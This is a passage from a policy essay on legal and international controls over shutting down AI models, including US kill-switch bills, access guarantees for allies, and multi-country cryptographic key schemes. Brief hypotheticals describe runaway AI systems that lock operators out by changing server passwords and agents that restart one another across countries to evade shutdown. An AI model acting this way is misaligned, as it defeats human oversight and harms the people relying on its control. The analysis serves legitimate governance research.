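Courts couldn't hear millions of separate appeals, so Congress could reserve the right to appeal for operators of essential services and groups representing other users, including foreign ones. The order could stay in force during the case. Judges would need a way to handle secret evidence when the user is a foreign ministry. The government could also avoid a ruling by lifting the order first, as happened to Legion. American courts sometimes decide such cases anyway when the disputed act is short-lived and likely to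 happen again, and Congress could instruct them to do so here.

### Access guarantees for other countries

Reiners argues that the United States could and should reassure Europeans by guaranteeing them access to American AI. So far, allies have received nothing firmer than the assurance India described. The value of a guarantee would depend on its details.

The central clause could borrow the trade-law principle of national treatment, under which a country treats foreign goods no worse than its own. The United States would promise not to cut off users in a partner country unless it also cut off American users who posed the same danger. Foreign users had this protection by accident in June, and a guarantee would preserve it once providers can check users' nationality.

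Any AI guarantee must include a safety exception, and most guarantees would fail because of it. The main world trade treaty lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, and the United States has long held that nobody else may judge whether the government was right. An AI guarantee with the same exception would be nearly worthless. The exception should apply only when the government has made the technical finding that its own kill switch law requires.

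For any restriction without such a finding, the guarantee could require 30 days' notice. In the earlier example, a country that needed 30 days to switch suppliers stood to lose $1.5 billion. With that notice, it could switch before the block began and would face little more than the work of switching. The safety exception would still allow action without notice in a real emergency.

The guarantee also has to cover new models, or Washington could keep its promise while giving a partner nothing better than last year's version. Providers have commercial reasons to release some models late in some countries, so Washington should promise only that it won't cause the delay.

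No foreign court could force an American president to honour these rules. American courts could enforce them if they were written into a statute, though Congress could repeal it. A treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Partners could add a penalty by making some of their exports to the United States conditional on continued access. Reiners reports that the EU and Canada are looking to band together to strengthen their bargaining power. The United States would give up some leverage under these rules, which the present administration seems unwilling to do, but it would keep customers who might otherwise leave. The five senators are also concerned about losing customers.

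### Closing the other routes

These rules bind only orders issued under the law that contains them. If another law lets officials reach the same result more easily, they can use that one. Commerce's private export letters, for example, require no independent finding, publication, expiry date or interagency review. A careful kill switch law therefore has to bar officials from using any other power for the same purpose.

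Besides export law, the government could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings with foreigners. Most American sanctions rest on it. An exception called the Berman Amendment bars the president from using the Act to restrict informational materials. Whether a model's answers count as informational materials is unsettled. Rasser notes that Legion's lawsuit relied on that exception and on the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down tariffs that the administration had imposed under emergency powers. The tariff ruling may help less than Legion hoped, because the Act expressly mentions prohibiting transactions but not tariffs.

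None of the main proposals clearly closes these routes. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the Kill Switch Act has no clause limiting export controls or any other power. Anthropic's draft would leave export controls and the government's other national security authorities in place, according to Cimino's statement, which Mowshowitz reprints. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on a written finding, according to Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The same Secretary runs export controls, so unless the final law made the new procedure exclusive, a Secretary who had made no finding could send an export-control letter instead. The Remote Access Security Act would widen the export route.

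Congress has spent more effort on a different question of exclusivity, whether federal law should override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan published a new summary on 19 November, under which states could keep laws stricter than the federal one. Lieu, the Kill Switch Act's main sponsor, also wants federal rules to be a minimum. Neither position restrains the federal government's other powers.

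US wiretap law offers an encouraging precedent for an exclusivity clause, but also a warning. In 1978 Congress passed a law on intelligence wiretaps and made it, together with the criminal wiretap law, the "exclusive means" of conducting such surveillance. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised some wiretaps without the required warrants. His lawyers later argued that Congress had implicitly allowed this when it authorised military force. In 2008 Congress restated the rule and added that another law could create an exception only by doing so expressly. A kill switch law should include the 2008 wording from the start.

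If a law is the only legal basis for a shutdown and its trigger is too narrow, officials facing a danger nobody foresaw will have no other power to use. Such a law therefore needs a broader trigger than one that export controls can supplement. It should also leave in place ordinary controls that don't shut down a public service, such as a ban on sending model weights to a foreign army or a sanction on a named arms dealer.

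### The June order and the tariff ban

The table applies the rules to the June 2026 order and to the hypothetical country that blocks a rival's users until the rival drops its tariffs. Each row assumes that officials follow the rule and can't use another law instead.

| Safeguard | June 2026 order | Ban during a tariff dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Independent finding | Probably changes it: a repair looks more likely than a shutdown | Stops it: there is no danger to find |
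| Function, not nationality | Changes it: the order names the hacking help, and Americans are covered too | Stops it |
| Least disruptive measure | Changes it: Anthropic gets time to patch | Little effect alone: the ban is already narrow |
| Expiry after 30 days | No effect: it ended after 18 | Little effect: the threat works within days |
| Published reasons | Speeds up the argument, but doesn't block the order | Forces officials to invent a danger |
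| Equal treatment of models | Probably changes it: officials must explain why rivals stayed online | No effect: every provider blocks the same country |
| Fallback model | Little effect: Anthropic's other models stayed online | Weakens the threat, if foreign hospitals may use it |
| No unrelated demands | Little effect: the main demand was a repair | Stops it |
| Appeal for users | Too slow to matter | May succeed, probably after the damage |
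| Access guarantee | Officials must treat Americans and partners alike | Stops it for partner countries, or gives them notice |

Under the full set of rules, a 72-hour review of the June jailbreak could have begun on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary, and the testers' findings would have been due on Sunday. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the testers would have found a real but narrow flaw that other models shared, and Fable 5 could have stayed online while the company fixed it. The government's unpublished assessment might have supported a stronger response, in which case the order would have covered Americans as well and officials would have had to give their reasons.

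The rules would have made less difference for Mythos 5, where the worry was which organisations had access. Officials could still have asked Anthropic to remove the South Korean company they suspected if they produced evidence about it, but they couldn't have removed every foreign partner because of that one company.

The tariff ban fails several of the rules, but that offers little protection unless the shutdown law is the government's only legal way to block access. Otherwise the president could declare an economic emergency and block the other country's users under a different statute, and most of the second column would no longer apply. Of the rules in the table, only an access guarantee that covered every federal power would still bind. Officials could also informally ask providers to withdraw from the country "voluntarily". A duty to record such requests might discourage this, though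 a company that wants government contracts has little reason to report one.

### Whether emergency powers spread anyway

Sceptics doubt that any wording will limit a shutdown power to safety. Congress passed the 1977 emergency powers law partly to restrain presidents who had stretched an older wartime statute, but in 2025 President Trump used the 1977 law to impose tariffs on most of the world. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. In June, an export law written with chips and machinery in mind was used to shut down a chat service.

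The record supports them on expiry dates, because officials can renew orders out of habit. The evidence on the other rules is more mixed. The wording of the law did matter in the tariff case, where the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs because the text did not authorise them, but by then they had been in force for about a year. That is far too long for a customer that has lost an AI model, so the deadlines need to work without a judge. If an order lapses after 72 hours unless officials publish a finding, a provider can restore service when they fail to publish one, without waiting for a court.

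The sceptics are right to oppose a new law that leaves the older powers in place, as the Kill Switch Act would in its present form. But if they defeated a law that replaced those powers, officials would keep them.

### Whether the safeguards are too slow

The opposite complaint is that officials have no time to make findings and give reasons in a real emergency. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which an AI system has disabled air traffic control while planes are in the air. Mowshowitz, who favours a strong switch, wants officials to shut a model down first and argue about it later.

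Most of the safeguards allow a quick shutdown, because they apply after the model goes offline. Officials could issue the first order on a one-page statement naming the danger, the function and the narrowest measure likely to stop it. The Atlantic Council wants officials to write a finding before the order, but would give them 48 hours to send it to the relevant committees of Congress. In an active attack, the technical finding could follow within 72 hours. The repair conditions, appeals and any renewal would come later. The delay before the shutdown would be the time it takes to write a page, which is short compared with the eight days that passed in July before OpenAI's own alarm went off.

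A faster order wouldn't help much in the newspaper's scenario either, because the system has also changed the passwords on its own servers. The people who run the model would be locked out and unable to obey, so someone would have to cut off the machines.

The 72-hour limit could let a dangerous model come back online if the testers haven't finished. To prevent this, a judge could extend the order for a few days on evidence that testing was under way and the danger was plausible. American workplace safety law offers a precedent for such quick hearings. As Mowshowitz notes, it lets the government get a temporary order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. Officials might come to rely on extensions, so the law should allow only one or two. The testers will also need far more than 30 staff to meet the deadline.

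## Sharing control of the switch between countries

Even with all these rules in law, foreign customers would depend on one country's restraint. Requiring that country's government to get other countries' agreement before cutting anyone off would make the power harder to misuse, but might slow its response in an emergency.

Existing international agreements offer little basis for sharing control. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which compares legal powers to halt AI systems, lists nothing binding under the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, or under the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024.

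### Four forms of shared control

**Notice and consultation** is the least demanding arrangement for governments. A government that shuts down a model tells the others what it has stopped and why, and consults them before deciding how long the order should last. Under ControlAI's more demanding proposal, a leader who found that systems trained with a certain amount of computing power were catastrophically dangerous would warn the other leaders, and all of them would shut down systems near that level. ControlAI models this on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour. It also wants drills every six months that take all advanced AI services offline for five minutes.

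The drills would expose a broken switch before an emergency, but they would also show every government who would be hurt most by an outage. The warnings are easier to abuse, because a country with weak models loses little when everyone shuts down the strongest ones and so has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

A joint technical body could certify that an incident is real. Officials who wanted to use a danger as a pretext would then have to convince engineers who don't work for them. *Taking control* (2023) proposed giving an international institution its own emergency kill switch to halt development or withdraw a model from use. That would be quicker than certification followed by a separate decision, but nobody outside the institution would check its judgement.

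**A veto for affected countries** gives them the most protection, but it works worst in an emergency. Suppose an outage would affect forty countries, and each would independently agree in time in 90% of emergencies. All forty would agree in time in only about 1.5% of emergencies. Governments could limit the veto to orders that single out one country, but that country would nearly always refuse, even if its own intelligence service was behind the attack that prompted the order.

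**Shared cryptographic keys** would make the agreement harder to break. If chips needed a signed licence to run, several countries could hold the signing keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a security processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and can block work that breaks its rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set those rules. Petrie and colleagues propose relying on openly published hardware because they think it extremely difficult to find a third party that every major power would trust.

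### What the main proposals would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it can be done safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, less than the amount used to train some existing models. Runs above 10^22 would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth) into declared and monitored sites.

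The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's executive council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under the council could pause a training run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities. In an emergency, the body's director could also change some limits immediately for up to 30 days, though either council member could veto the change. These powers mainly concern training, and the draft doesn't clearly give the technical body power to stop a public model that is attacking hospitals.

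The consensus rule also weakens the checks on the two founders. The council must approve any surprise inspection, so each founder could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Other countries would have no vote, so a Spanish hospital would depend on two governments instead of one.

The treaty allows "Protective Actions", including sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes, as a last resort against a forbidden project. A country taking such action would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and stop once those conditions were met. A national shutdown law could include the same requirements. But the council would review each action by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a ruling against itself.

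Scher and colleagues leave shared switches out of the treaty text but suggest them for countries worried that others will withdraw. One version would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's large clusters. In another, new chips would keep running only with approval from several countries.

Sharing a switch can spread leverage among countries without removing it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a similar arrangement in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power. They don't expect anyone to use it regularly, but they expect it to give countries that are behind in AI the leverage to make the leaders slow down or share technology. Slowing down might reduce a danger, but sharing technology would not make any model safer, so demanding it would bear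 both marks of coercion.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that an agreement limiting training last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safely resuming development. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or destroy its large clusters. None of the existing weapons and environmental treaties that Finke examined specified when its purpose would be achieved and the treaty would end. The AI Kill Switch Act has much the same gap.

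All these agreements need verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides this into two tasks, checking that declared computing follows the rules and that no large undeclared computing exists. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks, including functions built into chips, taps on the network links between chips, and sensors that record power use. Confirming a shutdown should be easier than confirming what a training run contains, because a halted data centre draws much less power. But a power sensor can't show whether someone copied the model's weights to another site before the shutdown.

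### Any three of five keys

In a k-of-n scheme, n parties each hold a key, and any k of them can act together. If five governments hold keys and a shutdown needs three, the chips shut down only when the order has three valid signatures. Two governments can't order a shutdown by themselves or block one that the other three support.

Requiring more keys prevents more misuse but makes emergency orders more likely to fail. Suppose each of five holders would wrongly consent to a misuse 10% of the time, independently of the others. If one key is enough, the chance that at least one holder consents is

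1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

If an order needs three keys, the chance is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five holders consent:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.9%

Suppose that in a real emergency officials have a 90% chance of reaching each holder in time, and that every holder they reach agrees. The same formula, with 0.9 and 0.1 swapped, gives the last column.

| Keys needed, out of five | Chance that a misuse goes through | Chance that an emergency order succeeds |
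|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 8% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three of the five keys is a good compromise on these numbers. Requiring all five would make misuse almost impossible, but 40% of emergency orders would fail.

A licence that needs renewal can reverse these results. If all five holders must sign every renewal, any one can stop the chips by refusing, and the risk of misuse returns to 41%. The switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters have the same weakness, since each works with a single key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. With five such states, a chip would stop only if all five refused. That almost rules out misuse, but if renewals from a holder who can't be reached continue automatically,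 a real emergency order again succeeds only 59% of the time.

### Allies, pressure and the Clipper Chip

These figures depend on the holders deciding independently, which governments often don't. If two of the five always follow a third, that third government effectively has three keys, and the chance of misuse under a three-key rule rises from 0.9% to 10%. Requiring four keys would lower it to about 2%.

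A government that wants to misuse the switch will already have turned its own key. It needs two of the other four countries to agree, which happens about 5% of the time if each has a 10% chance of consenting. If it can threaten two of them with tariffs, so that each gives in half the time, its chance rises to 35%. A country that depends on the same government for its AI is a poor choice of keyholder, because the government can get its consent by threatening to cut off that AI, which is the threat keyholders are supposed to prevent.

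Emergencies can also affect all the holders at once. If an attack cuts off communication with everyone in 5% of cases, a three-key order succeeds 94% of the time instead of 99%.

Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could collude to restrict chips used mainly by one country. They expect major powers to insist on a veto for this reason. If the United States and China each had a veto, a three-key order would need both of them and at least one of the other three holders. With the same 90% chance of reaching each holder, the order would succeed in 81% of emergencies.

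Splitting the keys doesn't protect against faults in the mechanism that checks them. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip introduced in 1993 with built-in government access, as a warning against kill switches. The government divided each Clipper key between two agencies so that neither could read messages alone, but both agencies answered to the same president. In 1994 a researcher found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access, and adding more keyholders would not have prevented this.

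### Stopping a system at home and cutting off others

Countries don't need to share control of every shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for intervening, and for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. The principle concerns companies, but governments could adopt a similar division:

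- A government may immediately stop any AI system running on its own territory, as long as it stops the system for everyone, and must notify other affected governments.
- A government needs the consent of other keyholders to deny foreigners a system that it leaves running at home, or to disable machines in another country.

Under these rules, the United States could have taken Fable 5 offline for everyone in June without anyone's consent. Lutnick's letter, which formally restricted only foreigners, would have needed consent. An order that began as protection for hospitals would also need consent if it stayed in force against a single country until that country made a trade concession. Closing an account because its owner is attacking hospitals should not need consent, whatever the owner's nationality.

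A harder case is a runaway system whose agents run in data centres in the United States, Brazil and Malaysia. Suppose they do $5 million of damage an hour, a third of it from each country. The United States stops its part after five hours and Brazil after ten. Malaysian officials doubt the evidence and do nothing, so the machines there run for 48 hours, until the keyholders agree to disable them. The total damage is $105 million. If the keyholders had needed to approve all three shutdowns and had taken the same 48 hours, the total would have been $240 million.

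The calculation assumes that each part works separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a dangerous process may involve several systems and organisations, and that other people or machines may already have acted on the original system's outputs. Switching off that system may then help but not stop the process. If agents in Malaysia can restart the ones in Brazil, the damage depends largely on the slowest country. Even if each of the three governments had a 90% chance of acting within a day, the chance that all three would do so is only 73%.

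The division works well for the two willing countries, but the outcome depends on how the keyholders deal with the third, Malaysia. If Malaysia held a key and the rule required unanimity, it could protect the system indefinitely. A three-of-five rule avoids that. Disabling the Malaysian data centre would still harm its other customers, so the order should end as soon as Malaysia stops the agents itself. If the machines had no shared licence, disabling the data centre would be impossible, and the other governments would have to use weaker measures, such as blocking network traffic or applying diplomatic pressure.

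### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that countries may restrain one another without a treaty or shared keys. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country sought dominance through superintelligent AI, its rivals would threaten to disable the project. They could start by spying and secretly degrading the training, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to missiles.

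Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a standoff that already exists in outline and suggesting how to keep it stable, not advocating attacks. They suggest that countries make clear what would provoke each kind of response, build data centres away from cities and let one another inspect them. Inspections would help a rival avoid attacking a data centre that only runs consumer services. Countries could also have joint off-switches, which would make sabotage less necessary.

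MAIM has the first mark of coercion, since one country threatens a rival with a loss unless the rival stops. Whether it has the second depends on what the threatening country fears. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the rival could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists both fears as motives for sabotage.

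If a country fears that its rival will lose control of an AI, its demand is about safety, and the rival could meet it by proving that the system is safe. If the country fears domination, better safeguards would not help, because a powerful AI that reliably obeys its rival is what it fears. It could reasonably call its demand self-defence, but it would still be using threats to preserve its relative power, so MAIM can be both a safety measure and coercion. One way to separate the two is to see whether the threats continue after inspectors certify that the project is under control, since safety would no longer explain them.

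Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs fail unpredictably, which makes the quieter forms of sabotage easier to hide. But a victim that mistakes an attack for a bug has no reason to change its plans, so the attack might delay one dangerous project without deterring the next. It could also damage the monitoring that keeps a risky model contained.

MAIM is also little use against an AI system already causing harm, because it is aimed at development projects. A government that discovered its own public model attacking hospitals would need a working switch, rather than having to rely on a hostile power to bomb the data centre.

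### What nuclear inspection suggests

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether countries without nuclear weapons are diverting nuclear material from civilian programmes to weapons. Scher and colleagues count more than 700 declared facilities that it monitors. Inspectors measure the material, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with what the country declared.

In 1992 the agency's samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made. When the agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, but withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, according to Finke, but that did not stop the weapons programme.

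The inspectors found the problem but had no power to shut anything down. They could report it to the agency's board, which could refer it to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto action. A joint AI body that only certified incidents would have the same weakness. It would still make pretexts harder to sustain, so it may be worth having even if it can't force a country to stop a dangerous system.

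Nuclear inspection is slower than an AI emergency would allow. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect any diversion of bomb-ready material within about a month. A model is also harder to account for than plutonium because it can be copied. Inspectors could count AI chips much as they account for plutonium, but even with a correct count they would not know which model the chips were running.

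The precedent of nuclear inspections is weakest for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. As recognised nuclear powers, they do not have to accept the full inspections required of other countries, though they open some civilian sites voluntarily. An AI agreement would need both to accept checks on their most valuable computing facilities, including some that their militaries may use.

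Iran's experience suggests that pressure may help to get inspectors into a country, but that a military attack can drive them out. Iran accepted unusually thorough inspections in the 2015 nuclear agreement, after years of sanctions and a cyberattack on its enrichment programme that the United States and Israel reportedly carried out. When the same two countries bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which ran the inspections.

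### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Aarne and Petrie estimate that even a 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep two rival powers in an agreement limiting AI. Their result can be illustrated with invented scores. Let the existing balance of power be worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race 1.5, losing it 0 and a catastrophe −1. Suppose the side that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Breaking it is then worth

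0.9 × (0.75 × 1.5) − 0.1 = 0.91

Breaking the agreement is worth less than 1, so both sides should stay. But if one side values winning at 2, breaking the agreement is worth 1.25 to that side, and it should leave. The result depends heavily on how much each government thinks it would gain from winning, which its rival can only guess.

The United States has more to lose than China from a limit on development. Finke assumes the United States will stay about seven months ahead, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses would last, because armed forces want some of the same abilities that make AI dangerous.

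A shared emergency switch would require less of countries, because safe development could continue. But Washington would still have to give up its current ability to cut off foreign users without asking anyone. An administration that would not give the EU even an informal guarantee of access seems unlikely to let China help decide when to use the switch. China has already questioned Nvidia about hidden access to the company's chips, and would be very unlikely to accept a switch designed in America.

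Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own security processor, and that a chip would lock down if the two processors disagreed. In their illustration, this raises the cost of security from 5% to 10%, which is affordable for a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. But they doubt that two sides could safely build the licence mechanism for each other, because a deliberate flaw might let one side restrict the other's chips. They prefer an openly designed processor that both sides could examine.

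Nobody is about to require the necessary hardware either. According to a sentence quoted by the Center for AI Safety, the Chip Security Act must not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch.

Notice and consultation look much more achievable. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required little of either side and nobody can verify it, but it shows that the two governments can make a narrow safety commitment while competing in everything else. A hotline for AI incidents would require little more. One government could use it to warn the other that AI agents were attacking networks from a particular data centre, and the government receiving the warning could decide whether to act.

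The United States could also start by sharing control with its allies. For example, it could require three of five allied governments, itself included, to approve any order that denied a model to foreigners but left Americans with access. These allies would be easier to pressure than China and more likely to follow Washington's lead, so the scheme would not achieve the 0.9% in the table. But an American president who wanted to use AI access in a tariff dispute would have to persuade two other governments that might be the next targets.
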